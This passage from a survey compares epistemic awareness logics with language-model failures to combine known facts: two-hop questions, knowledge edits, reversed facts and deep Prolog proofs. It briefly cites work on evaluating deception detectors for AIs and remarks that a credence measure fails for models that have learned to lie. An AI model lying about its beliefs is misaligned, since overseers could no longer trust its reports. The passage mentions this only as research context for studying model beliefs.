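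An experimenter also has to mention b without asserting it. In *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026), supplying the bridge in the prompt raised success on two-step questions from 13 to 27 out of 50. Awareness might explain the improvement, but the prompt also gave the model information it would otherwise have had to recall.

The second measure uses activations at the place where the next step reads them. For b, this is where the question refers to Lena's country. The results can differ sharply from the model's output. After editing, the models Shi tested recalled the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time. But when one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned the fact by plain fine-tuning, its activations at the bridge were closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 percent of two-step questions. Shi measured this at the layer where the second step finishes reading the bridge. The model was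 therefore usually aware of b by the third measure but often unaware of it by the second.

The location matters because a model may represent the bridge and then fail to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often retrieve the right bridge in the first step without using it in higher layers. This measure suits the partition logic best, because in the other two logics whether the model is aware of b makes no difference to a. The measure is awkward for a itself because the only step after a is the answer, so decoding a just before the model answers may amount to reading the answer early.

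With the third measure, Fagin and Halpern's logic predicts nothing, because asking directly for a is the test whose result we want to predict. In the other two logics, awareness of the rule includes awareness of a, so they predict that a model that gives b, h and the rule will also give a. This is their riskiest prediction, because a single omission counts against them. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) provides a precedent for the measure. It computes the awareness set from the agent's stock of beliefs instead of adding it separately, so an experimenter who has measured the beliefs cannot choose the awareness set.

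The fourth measure uses the suggestion by Fagin and colleagues that an agent is aware of what it can settle within a time limit. This requires an estimate of what the model can settle in time, made independently of the answer being tested. One could base the estimate on the model's success on questions of the same form about other people. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) applies a fixed computation budget to implicit knowledge instead, defining it as what an algorithm with access to the model's probabilities could answer within that budget. Fagin and Halpern put no limit on implicit knowledge.

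Vocabulary-based awareness fits this measure badly. A model that can't determine whether *a* is true counts as unaware of *a*, and therefore of every sentence that contains *a*. That includes the rule, even if the model has just stated it.

### Awareness relative to a prompt

Kubono and Tojo define awareness by which information is available to an agent "at a given moment", and a model that answers a question about Lena's citizenship in one conversation need not have b available in the next. So when a model gives b, h and the rule but misses a, the third measure does not yet refute vocabulary-based or partition logic, as it would if the model had one awareness set for all conversations.

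We write 𝒜(w, c) for the awareness set at world w after the text c. Let c₁ be a direct question about Lena's citizenship and c₂ the open question about her head of state. If b is in 𝒜(w, c₁) but not in 𝒜(w, c₂), then the model explicitly believes b in the first conversation and not in the second, although its information is the same in both. In the partition logic, the absence of b from 𝒜(w, c₂) can also make the model miss a. The closure proofs still hold, but only for beliefs the model holds after the same text.

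A model's information may also vary with the text. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to a model together with a particular text, not just to the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is more pessimistic and describes models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Models also readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

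This leaves too much freedom, because someone who can choose a new awareness set and accessibility relation R for every prompt can fit any pattern of answers. A reasonable restriction is to keep R fixed between prompts that give the model no new information about Lena, and to let only awareness change. "Could Lena be Japanese?" is meant to give no new information, but the model might treat it as evidence that she is. Asking another group of copies "Could Lena be Brazilian?" would test this. If they name Brazil's head of state, mentioning a country has changed what the model believes, and the success of the first question is no evidence for awareness.

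Fagin and Halpern's "society of minds" logic is another way to describe such a model. It gives an agent several clusters of beliefs, which may contradict each other. Treating each conversation as a cluster would also cover a model that says Lena is Japanese in one conversation and denies it in another.

### All-or-nothing awareness and graded answers

In all three logics, a sentence is either in the awareness set or not, and the agent either believes it explicitly or doesn't. A language model, however, assigns probabilities to possible answers and may give the right one in six attempts out of ten.

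When such a model answers at once, the text before the answer is the same in all ten attempts, and so are the activations, apart from small numerical differences. Only the choice of the next word is random. By the first two measures, the model is therefore aware of a in all ten attempts or in none, rather than in six, so awareness can't explain why its answers vary. If the model reasons in writing first, its awareness can differ between attempts, because the text before the answer can differ.

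Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to turn the probabilities of words into a degree of belief, or credence. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability of answers that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) the total probability of answers that dissent. Then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

The ratio leaves out all other answers, so a refusal to discuss the topic does not count as doubt. This is a serious drawback for studying omissions. Suppose a model asked about a says "I don't know" with probability 0.97, "yes" with 0.02 and "no" with 0.01. Its credence in a is 0.02/0.03, or about two thirds, although it almost never says "yes". The question also contains a, so by the first measure, measuring credence in a makes the model aware of a. Hofweber and colleagues note that their definition also does not work for a model that has learned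 to lie.

One could turn credences into beliefs with a threshold, as Calderon and colleagues do with the share of correct answers, but thresholds can produce apparent failures of closure. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in b and 0.7 in h, and belief requires a credence above 0.5. The model believes both, but if they are independent, its credence in "b and h" should be 0.49. It may then not believe the consequence a, even though it has made no mistake.

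Probability theory shows how to avoid this. Since a follows from b and h together, credences that obey the laws of probability satisfy

$$cr(a) \geq cr(b \land h) \geq cr(b) + cr(h) - 1.$$

If the model's credence is above 0.75 in both b and h, its credence in a should be above 0.5. An experimenter can therefore use thresholds of 0.75 for the component facts and 0.5 for the conclusion. If the model exceeds the threshold for both facts but not for the conclusion, the experimenter can treat this as a failure to combine them, provided that the model's credences in b and h were the same when it was asked about a.

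Adding probabilities to the logics themselves may change how they compare. Halpern and Pucella compared awareness with three other approaches to logical omniscience: listing what the agent knows, giving it an algorithm, and adding impossible worlds. In some settings all four can describe exactly the same states of knowledge, but they no longer can once probabilities are added.

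## Facts a model can state separately but does not combine

A two-hop question asks for something that follows from two facts, without naming the bridge that links them. In Lena's case, a model has to get from Lena to Japan and from Japan to H. Most of the experiments test latent reasoning, in which the model must answer immediately, without first writing "Japan". If a model can answer both single questions but not the two-hop one, its failure may be an example of the omission that standard epistemic logic rules out.

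### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family of models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both parts of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models as how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it gets both parts right. They used 100 questions from each of four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came among the smaller models, and there was none between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

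A correct answer does not prove that a model combined the facts, because it may have taken a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" only because her name often appears near the country's in its training text. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first entity (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

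A model can answer a two-step question correctly without showing any sign of the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's activations at each layer into the words they would produce as output. When Llama 3 (3B) translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any trace of the director. The model may have linked the film directly to the year, or represented the director in a form that the logit lens can't read.

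### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Teaching a model invented facts removes most shortcuts, because no earlier text can have linked the two ends of the chain. Balesni and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. When both facts were invented and came from separate documents, the models failed to combine them without writing out their reasoning. They could succeed when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one was invented and the other came from ordinary training. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, a name other researchers still use, although the results are more mixed than it suggests.

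Models are also unreliable when only one of the two facts is invented. Shi repeated this test with 1,380 questions about fictional people. For example, a person works at a real landmark, and the question asks for the landmark's city without naming the landmark. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B recalled every workplace but answered only 17 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, up from 8 percent before it had learned anything about these people. When the question named the landmark, it answered 67 percent correctly.

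In the main experiment, which Lena's case illustrates, Shi edited a fact about a real entity and then asked 213 questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. The models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Measurement | Range across the three models |
| --- | --- |
| Edited model recalls the new fact | 97–100% |
| Unedited model knows the second fact | 86–91% |
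| Unedited model answers the two-hop question from its original facts | 51–54% |
| Model edited by plain fine-tuning answers the two-hop question | 30% |

Suppose that the first two rates hold on the same chains. Then at most 3 percent of chains lack the first fact and at most 14 percent lack the second, so at most 17 percent lack either. In symbols,

$$P(\text{both facts}) \;\geq\; 0.97 + 0.86 - 1 \;=\; 0.83.$$

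The model can therefore state both facts on at least 83 percent of the chains but answers only 30 percent of the questions correctly. Even if all its correct answers fall on those chains, it can state both facts but misses the answer on at least 53 percent of all chains.

This calculation has a weakness, because Shi measured knowledge of the second fact before the edit, and fine-tuning also damages other knowledge. The edited models correctly answered only 65 to 83 percent of the unrelated questions that they had answered correctly before. If Llama-3-8B, the worst case at 65 percent, lost second facts at the same rate, it would know about 56 percent of them, and the lower bound for having both facts would drop from 83 to 53 percent, which is still well above 30 percent.

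Shi's results make it unlikely that the models simply haven't learned how to combine the facts. CaKE, the editing method that adds practice questions, got 27 to 34 percent of these questions right, no better than plain fine-tuning. The unedited models answered about half of the same kinds of questions correctly from their original facts. When the new fact came second in the chain instead of first, plain fine-tuning gave the right answer 81 to 89 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the answer is then exactly the text the model was fine-tuned to produce.

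### Replacing the bridge inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every word, the word's hidden state. Shi tested whether the hidden state at the bridge causes the failure by replacing it, a technique known as patching. In Lena's case the steps are as follows:

1. Give the unedited model the sentence "This is about Japan" and record its hidden state at the word "Japan".
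2. Give the edited model the two-hop question about Lena's country.
3. At one of the layers where the second hop reads the bridge, replace the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes her country with the recorded one, and let the model finish.

Inserting the right entity raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the editing method, to 54 or 55 percent. The other two models reached between 35 and 51 percent. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one never gave more than 20 percent, so the improvement depends on which entity is inserted.

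In a separate test on unedited models, inserting the bridge helped at early and middle layers but not at late ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the best range was layers 2 to 10. Shi concludes that the second hop starts using the bridge in the middle layers, so a bridge that appears later doesn't help. Fine-tuning mostly changes the model's predictions near its output and leaves the earlier representation of "Lena's country" about as far from Japan as it was before the edit.

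Even after patching, the edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored about 55 percent, compared with 68 percent for the unedited model with the same patch. That is roughly four fifths of the unedited model's score, and editing had also left roughly four fifths of the model's unrelated knowledge intact. The loss of second facts may therefore explain most of the remaining difference.

Shi also turned the diagnosis into a training method, LEGIBLE. It adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

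$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(\text{Lena's country}) - e_t(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}.$$

Here h_t is the edited model's hidden state at layer t, and e_t is the unedited model's state at the word "Japan" in the neutral sentence. The term is zero when the later layers receive the same state for "Lena's country" as for "Japan". Another term keeps the representations of a few other people's countries unchanged. With no two-hop questions in its training data, LEGIBLE raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than the unedited models achieved with their own facts. When Shi put the old entity back into the bridge of models trained with a version of this method, accuracy fell from just over 50 percent to between 12 and 31 percent.

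### A second fact that the upper layers cannot use

Other models represent the bridge entity but still fail at the second hop. For *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zili Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer, the usual architecture of language models, from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact individually, but the two-hop examples used only 95 percent of them. The researchers could then test the model on the remaining 5 percent, which it had learned individually but never seen combined with other facts.

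The researchers then tried to fix the failure with a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice and feeds the output of the first pass into the second.

| First fact used in training compositions? | Second fact used in training compositions? | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial success, later in training | 97% |
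| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard transformer's success depends on the second fact. With the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the bridge had a high probability by the fifth of the model's eight layers. They then replaced the bridge's hidden state with the state for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly after more of these swaps, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at the same time. The model had come to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

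The model fails because of how it learned the second fact. When it learns "H is Japan's head of state" as a single fact, the lower layers map "Japan" to H, and the upper layers only have to turn H into an output. In a two-hop question, Japan first appears around the fifth layer, so the upper layers would have to get from Japan to H. Training has not taught them to do this for a fact that never appeared in a composition. To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the final layer's state from the fifth layer's. It was almost perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to do more than produce an output.

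Looping solves the problem because it feeds the bridge from the first pass back into the layers that already hold the second fact. It also worked on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, although less well, with 62 to 66 percent accuracy when the training compositions had used neither fact.

### What the training data has to contain

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a home city, a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. Some of the people also appeared in two-hop texts, while the rest appeared only in their own biographies.

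With biographies alone, the models answered about 97 percent of single questions and 1 percent of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop texts raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76 percent on people who appeared in those texts, even when the final round of question training had left those people out. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent under all nine ways of writing the texts, and models with 774 million parameters did no better than models with 124 million.

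Results also depended on whether the training texts named the bridge. Training only on texts that named it gave 2 percent correct answers, compared with 54 to 71 percent for texts that left it out. Texts that named the bridge helped only when the training data also contained texts without it. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learn associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. That may be too pessimistic for language models in general, since these models were trained on only two relations between people, in artificial biographies.

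A model that has learned to combine facts can lose the ability. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that controlled studies usually train a model only on the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every word. They built a world with two separate groups of 500 entities, trained models on two-hop sentences about one group, and tested them on the other. A standard transformer and a plain looped one each correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of the test questions.

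That result seems to contradict the success of looping in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, but Zili Zhang and colleagues trained on about seven two-hop examples for each single fact in the composed group, while Zhang and Chen used two. Zhang and Chen say that a looped model can succeed with many more examples.

The looped model Baton turns its guess about the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, back into an ordinary input word before the second pass. When trained only on answers, its best variants reached 98 to 100 percent accuracy and stayed there. When one of these variants was trained on every word, its accuracy peaked at 78 percent on average and then declined, ending between 14 and 86 percent in different runs. The decline happened in the second hop, while the model could still recall both facts.

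Next-word training can interfere with identifying the bridge between two facts. In a phrase such as "Ann's mother's birthplace", the model is trained to predict "birthplace" after "Ann's mother's", but to answer the question it needs to work out who the mother is at about that point. In one Baton variant, training on every word produced no composition at all. When Zhang and Chen removed this one conflicting target, accuracy peaked at 81 to 98 percent, then fell for reasons they have not fully explained.

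Scale alone does not guarantee success either. The largest models in Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) have eight billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Each prompt gives three people's birth years, says which of them shares a birth year with each of three other people, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. The eight-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and most of this advantage vanished after 500 tokens of unrelated text. Since the prompt contains all the facts, the models are failing to combine facts they have just read rather than failing to recall stored ones. They were base models, without the later training that products receive. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning early in training, which fits Karmim and colleagues' finding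 that exposure matters.

### Larger and more recent models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, but the best recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?", choosing facts unlikely to appear together in training text.

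| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini result is a little uncertain because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to discourage it indirectly.

Accuracy depends on whether the model has to look up the facts in order. Gemini 3 Pro got 91.5 percent right when adding an element's atomic number to a person's age at death, a task in which it can look up both facts at the same time. A two-hop question also uses two stored facts, but the model needs the first before it can look up the second. None of the awareness logics distinguishes these two kinds of task.

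GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, went further in September 2026. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that it can manage chains of four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was informal, with 24 prompts and at least 20 attempts at each. One group of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a city's airport takes its name. The prompts differ in how they identify the city:

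| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Einstein's birth city instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The last two prompts differ only in that one requires the model to know where Einstein was born. A model this capable almost certainly knows this, yet its accuracy falls from 62 to 20 percent on that prompt. Closure has no limit on the number of steps, so a failure on a long chain of known facts contradicts standard epistemic logic as much as a failure on a short one.

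Looping may partly explain Astra's success. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped transformer of the kind that Zili Zhang and colleagues tested on a small scale. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and lets it carry more information from one pass to the next than a single written word would. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, which Subramani does not consider an explanation. People outside the company would need to compare looped and unlooped versions of the same model to settle this.

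Astra also leads when the prompt supplies the facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that it scored 100 percent on a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5. Other current models still have trouble combining stored facts. Detkov and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops, although they could state every fact in the chain separately.

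### General and vocabulary-based awareness

Fagin and Halpern's general logic can describe all the omissions in these experiments, including those that depend on training history or on the order of the two facts, because one can always leave the conclusion out of the awareness set. But the logic does not explain why a conclusion is missing in those cases and not in others.

If a model is aware of whatever is in the text, Fagin and Halpern's logic predicts that it will answer yes/no questions correctly. A result from Detkov and colleagues conflicts with this prediction. On invented networks, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 percent of the time, but they were near chance at verifying claims about points three steps away, even though those claims were in the text. Directly comparing open and yes/no questions about people like Lena would be a better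 test, but this result is already some evidence against combining the logic with the assumption that a model is aware of whatever is in the text.

Vocabulary-based awareness does worse if a model has a single awareness set for all conversations, because it then implies that a model that can state both facts must also know the conclusion. The clearest counterexample is Zhang and Chen's declining model. Its training covers all 1,000 entities and 50 relations in its world, so no concept is missing. The model still recalls both facts after its two-hop accuracy has fallen. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the failure either, because in this logic an agent knows every logical truth it can express.

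The logic can still account for the omission if the awareness set varies with the prompt. But the choice of awareness set for that prompt then explains the omission, as in Fagin and Halpern's logic, and the vocabulary condition adds nothing to the explanation.

### The partition logic

In the partition logic, a model may fail to conclude a (H is the head of state of Lena's country) because it is unaware of b (Lena is a citizen of Japan) or h (H is Japan's head of state). This explanation fits the two-hop results well if being aware of a fact means that the fact appears in the text. The open question contains neither b nor h, and models often answer it incorrectly. When the prompt included the facts, the models that Detkov and colleagues tested got at least 94 percent right on chains of up to three hops.

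The fit is loose, because accuracy can change a lot while the premises in the text stay the same. Greenblatt's figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that end with the numbers from 1 to 300, which raised two-hop accuracy from 46 to 60 percent even though they state no fact about the question. This is probably because the extra words give the model more computation before it answers. That explanation would fit the measure on which a model is aware of whatever it can settle within a fixed amount of computation, but it does not depend on which sentences are in the text.

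Shi's experiment on old knowledge is an even better test. Shi trained Qwen2.5-7B again on facts it already knew, so the model gained no information. On 203 new two-hop questions whose parts the model could answer, accuracy was 75 percent before this training, 89 percent after LEGIBLE, and 57 percent after plain fine-tuning on the same sentences. Awareness logics were designed for cases close to this one, where the information stays the same but the ability to use it changes. But the questions also stayed the same, so if awareness means presence in the text, the model's awareness did not change and the logic can't explain the difference in accuracy.

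Perhaps awareness of b instead means that b is decodable from the activations where the second hop needs it. Patching seems to support this, because inserting Japan in the right place often restores the answer. Shi also compared questions within plain fine-tuning, CaKE and a related method. Models answered 36 to 45 percent of questions when the bridge was closer to the new entity at most of the layers where the second hop reads it, and 14 to 24 percent otherwise.

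Patching does more than direct attention to something the model already has, though. It inserts Japan, and inserting Brazil would presumably produce answers about Brazil. In the logic, becoming aware of b must leave the model's information unchanged, whereas overwriting a hidden state with the name of the right country is closer to supplying the answer to the first hop.

Models also fail when the bridge is already in place. Even in Shi's better group of questions, most answers were wrong. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the logit lens could decode the bridge, yet the standard transformer still failed whenever the second fact was new to composition. A defender of the partition logic could say that the model missed a because it was aware of b but unaware of h, but this adds little to the observation that it failed to find the answer. Once the model has reached Japan, decoding h means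 finding H, which is the answer, at the point where the model is about to give it.

Decoding also misses bridges that models seem to use, or that they don't need. Qwen2.5-7B correctly named who wrote each of 1,302 works, but at the place where a two-hop question refers to "the author of" the work, the logit lens found the author at most 0.1 percent of the time at any layer from 8 to 26. If that meant the model was unaware of the author, its success on about half of Shi's two-hop questions would be hard to explain. Under the partition logic, an unaware model can succeed only if its information determines the answer without the bridge, and one would have to assume this separately for each question it gets right.

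The partition logic therefore describes the effect of including facts in a prompt or leaving them out, but not what goes wrong inside the models, where a fact can be present in one layer and unusable in the next.

### Answers from before the edit

The errors so far have been omissions, but some in Shi's paper are contradictions. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5-7B named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After learning that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, the version with plain fine-tuning gave her country's official language as "Latvia", which is an omission. The version with CaKE answered "Russian", which contradicts the new fact if Latvian is the only official language.

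In all three logics, awareness only removes beliefs, so it cannot explain why a model answers "Rome" when it believes that gelato comes from Portugal and that Portugal's capital is Lisbon.

The hidden states suggest a simpler description. After plain fine-tuning, the bridge representation in Qwen2.5-7B usually stayed closer to the old entity than to the new one. The model says "Portugal" when asked where gelato comes from, but it may still be using the information that gelato is Italian when asked about the capital. If so, the accessibility relation R differs between the two conversations, and the error does not involve awareness.

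A wrong answer alone does not always show which bridge the second hop used. In one of Shi's examples, two edited models answered with the new bridge itself, the television producer Norman Lear, while their hidden states at the bridge were still closer to the old one, the novelist John le Carré. Their answers suggest that the models reached the new bridge and stopped there, but their hidden states suggest that the new bridge was never available to the second hop.

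## Failures when every concept is already in the prompt

A two-hop question does not name the bridge entity, so a defender of vocabulary-based awareness can say that the model was unaware of it. That reply is weaker when the prompt contains the terms the answer depends on, or when the model has already learned the same fact in the same terms. Models still make mistakes in these cases. In the oldest well-documented example, a model can recall certain facts in only one direction.

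### Reversed facts

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the training text always put the name first, and for another 30 it always put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. Other facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

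| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training text put the name before the description and the question gave the description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the data.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

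When the facts were in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size, including one with only 350 million parameters, reversed at least 97 percent of them. The models can therefore reverse such a sentence, and they have the concepts it requires. As with two-hop questions, the difficulty is in using a fact stored in the weights.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B", so it defines the reversal task by pairs of inverse relations, such as "x directed y" and "y was directed by x". Under both vocabulary-based awareness and the partition logic, an agent that knows one sentence in such a pair also knows the other.

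In both logics, an agent can know one of two equivalent sentences without knowing the other if the other contains an unfamiliar term. These two sentences contain the same names and the same relation.

In Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, an agent can be aware of one sentence but not the other, just as it can be aware of "p or q" but not "q or p". But this works only if the formal language has two ways to write the fact. Both sentences normally become D(d, t), for "d directed t", in first-order logic, so the agent is aware of both or neither.

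The prediction of success assumes one awareness set for both questions. Letting the set vary with what the prompt mentions would not explain why only one of the questions is hard, because each leaves out one of the two names. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" does not mention Daphne Barrington, and "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" does not mention the film, yet models often answer the second question.

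Including the missing name does help. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled more with open reverse questions than with open direct ones, but were no worse at reverse questions in a multiple-choice test. Fagin and Halpern's logic predicts this if reading an option makes a model aware of it. A simpler explanation is that once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played, which is the direction it learned. This also explains why the open direct question is easier than the open reverse one.

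Calderon and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now about a year old, so scale had not eliminated the problem by then. Reasoning in writing let the models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and it helped most with reverse questions and rarely mentioned facts.

### Why a model learns only one direction

Predicting the next word of "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" trains a model to get from the name to the film, but not from the film to the name. Berglund and colleagues suspected this, and Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested it in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by hiding parts of each sentence and training models to fill them in.

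With ordinary next-word training, accuracy on reversed facts was near zero. When training sometimes hid the first entity, BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reversed 86 percent of facts about invented celebrities, and Gemma-3 4B reversed 45 percent. When training hid other parts of the sentence but never the first entity, both models scored zero. A model has to be trained to produce a name before it can answer a reversed question with that name.

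Even the successful models did not seem to store a single fact that they could read in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' activations just before they answered a question and its reverse, and found them far apart. They also trained a linear classifier on the difference between two activations, to tell whether the pair came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and an unrelated one. For Gemma, it did no better than chance. The models may still connect the two directions nonlinearly, which this test could not detect.

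In awareness logic, a model that knows "A is B" also implicitly knows "B is A", because no possible world makes one true and the other false. This description is misleading if the model stores the two directions separately. "Implicit knowledge" then means only that the reverse follows from what the model knows, since the model may contain nothing that awareness could make explicit.

Other researchers have blamed asymmetric weights, a bias in how models recall facts, or inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reviews these explanations and reports that adding regularising examples to the training data overcomes the failure, even in a one-layer transformer. An awareness set would represent all these causes as the same missing sentence.

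### Longer derivations from the same premises

Another test of awareness keeps the rest of the prompt the same and varies how many steps it takes to derive the conclusion. If a model is aware of whatever is in the text, all three logics predict success however long the derivation is, because the text contains the premises, the rules and the proposed conclusion. If the model's computation is limited, accuracy should fall as the derivation gets longer.

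*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested models on small programs in Prolog, a language made of facts and rules. A rule might be that p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) both hold. The models had to decide whether a given statement could be proved, and guessing would be right half the time. All eight models could reason at length before answering. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 67 percent of the time on proofs 20 rules deep, and most of the others were near chance beyond depth 10.

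Those deeper proofs came with longer programs, which grew from a median of 133 tokens to 62,000. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each one. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models:

| Depth of proof | A new program for each depth | The same programs at every depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
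| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 6 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

In the last column, accuracy falls by 17 percentage points although the premises and vocabulary stay the same. This contradicts the assumption that a model is aware of everything in the text and can use whatever it is aware of. The length of the text also matters. At depth 0, the model only has to find a fact, but it does so less reliably in a program of 2,600 tokens than in one of 133.

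The result is less decisive against other measures of awareness, because a deeper proof also uses more premises. If a model notices each of n premises independently with probability p, it notices them all with probability pⁿ, so even a small chance of overlooking each one makes failure more likely in a deeper proof. In the partition logic, the failure could then count as unawareness of a premise, even though the premise is in the text.

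The models' explanations may be weak evidence of which premise they overlooked. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable statements on the ground that some condition was unsupported, although the program supported it. But the models also answered "unprovable" more often as the proofs got deeper, whether or not that was right. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly called a statement unprovable, it identified the missing fact only 11 percent of the time. It may therefore have given up on the provable statements and named an arbitrary obstacle.

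Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found that the length of a chain of rules had almost no effect on models' accuracy. They gave 16 open-weight models chains of rules such as "if X₀ then X₁", with meaningless labels, and asked whether the last item was true. With 128 rules, 14 of the models were still right at least 95 percent of the time.

However, the correct answer in this test was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score. This seriously weakens the evidence from the seven instruction-tuned models, which were limited to 128 tokens per answer and usually said "True" even when the premises contradicted each other. The results for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b are better evidence. It correctly answered all 18 of its valid questions about 128-step chains, and it did not always say "True", since it gave the expected answer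 to 73 percent of the contradictory sets.

This success does not conflict with the Prolog results. A reasoning model can write more for a longer chain, so its computation can grow with the length of the chain. Each rule in these chains also leads to only one next rule, whereas a Prolog rule often has several conditions that each need their own proof.

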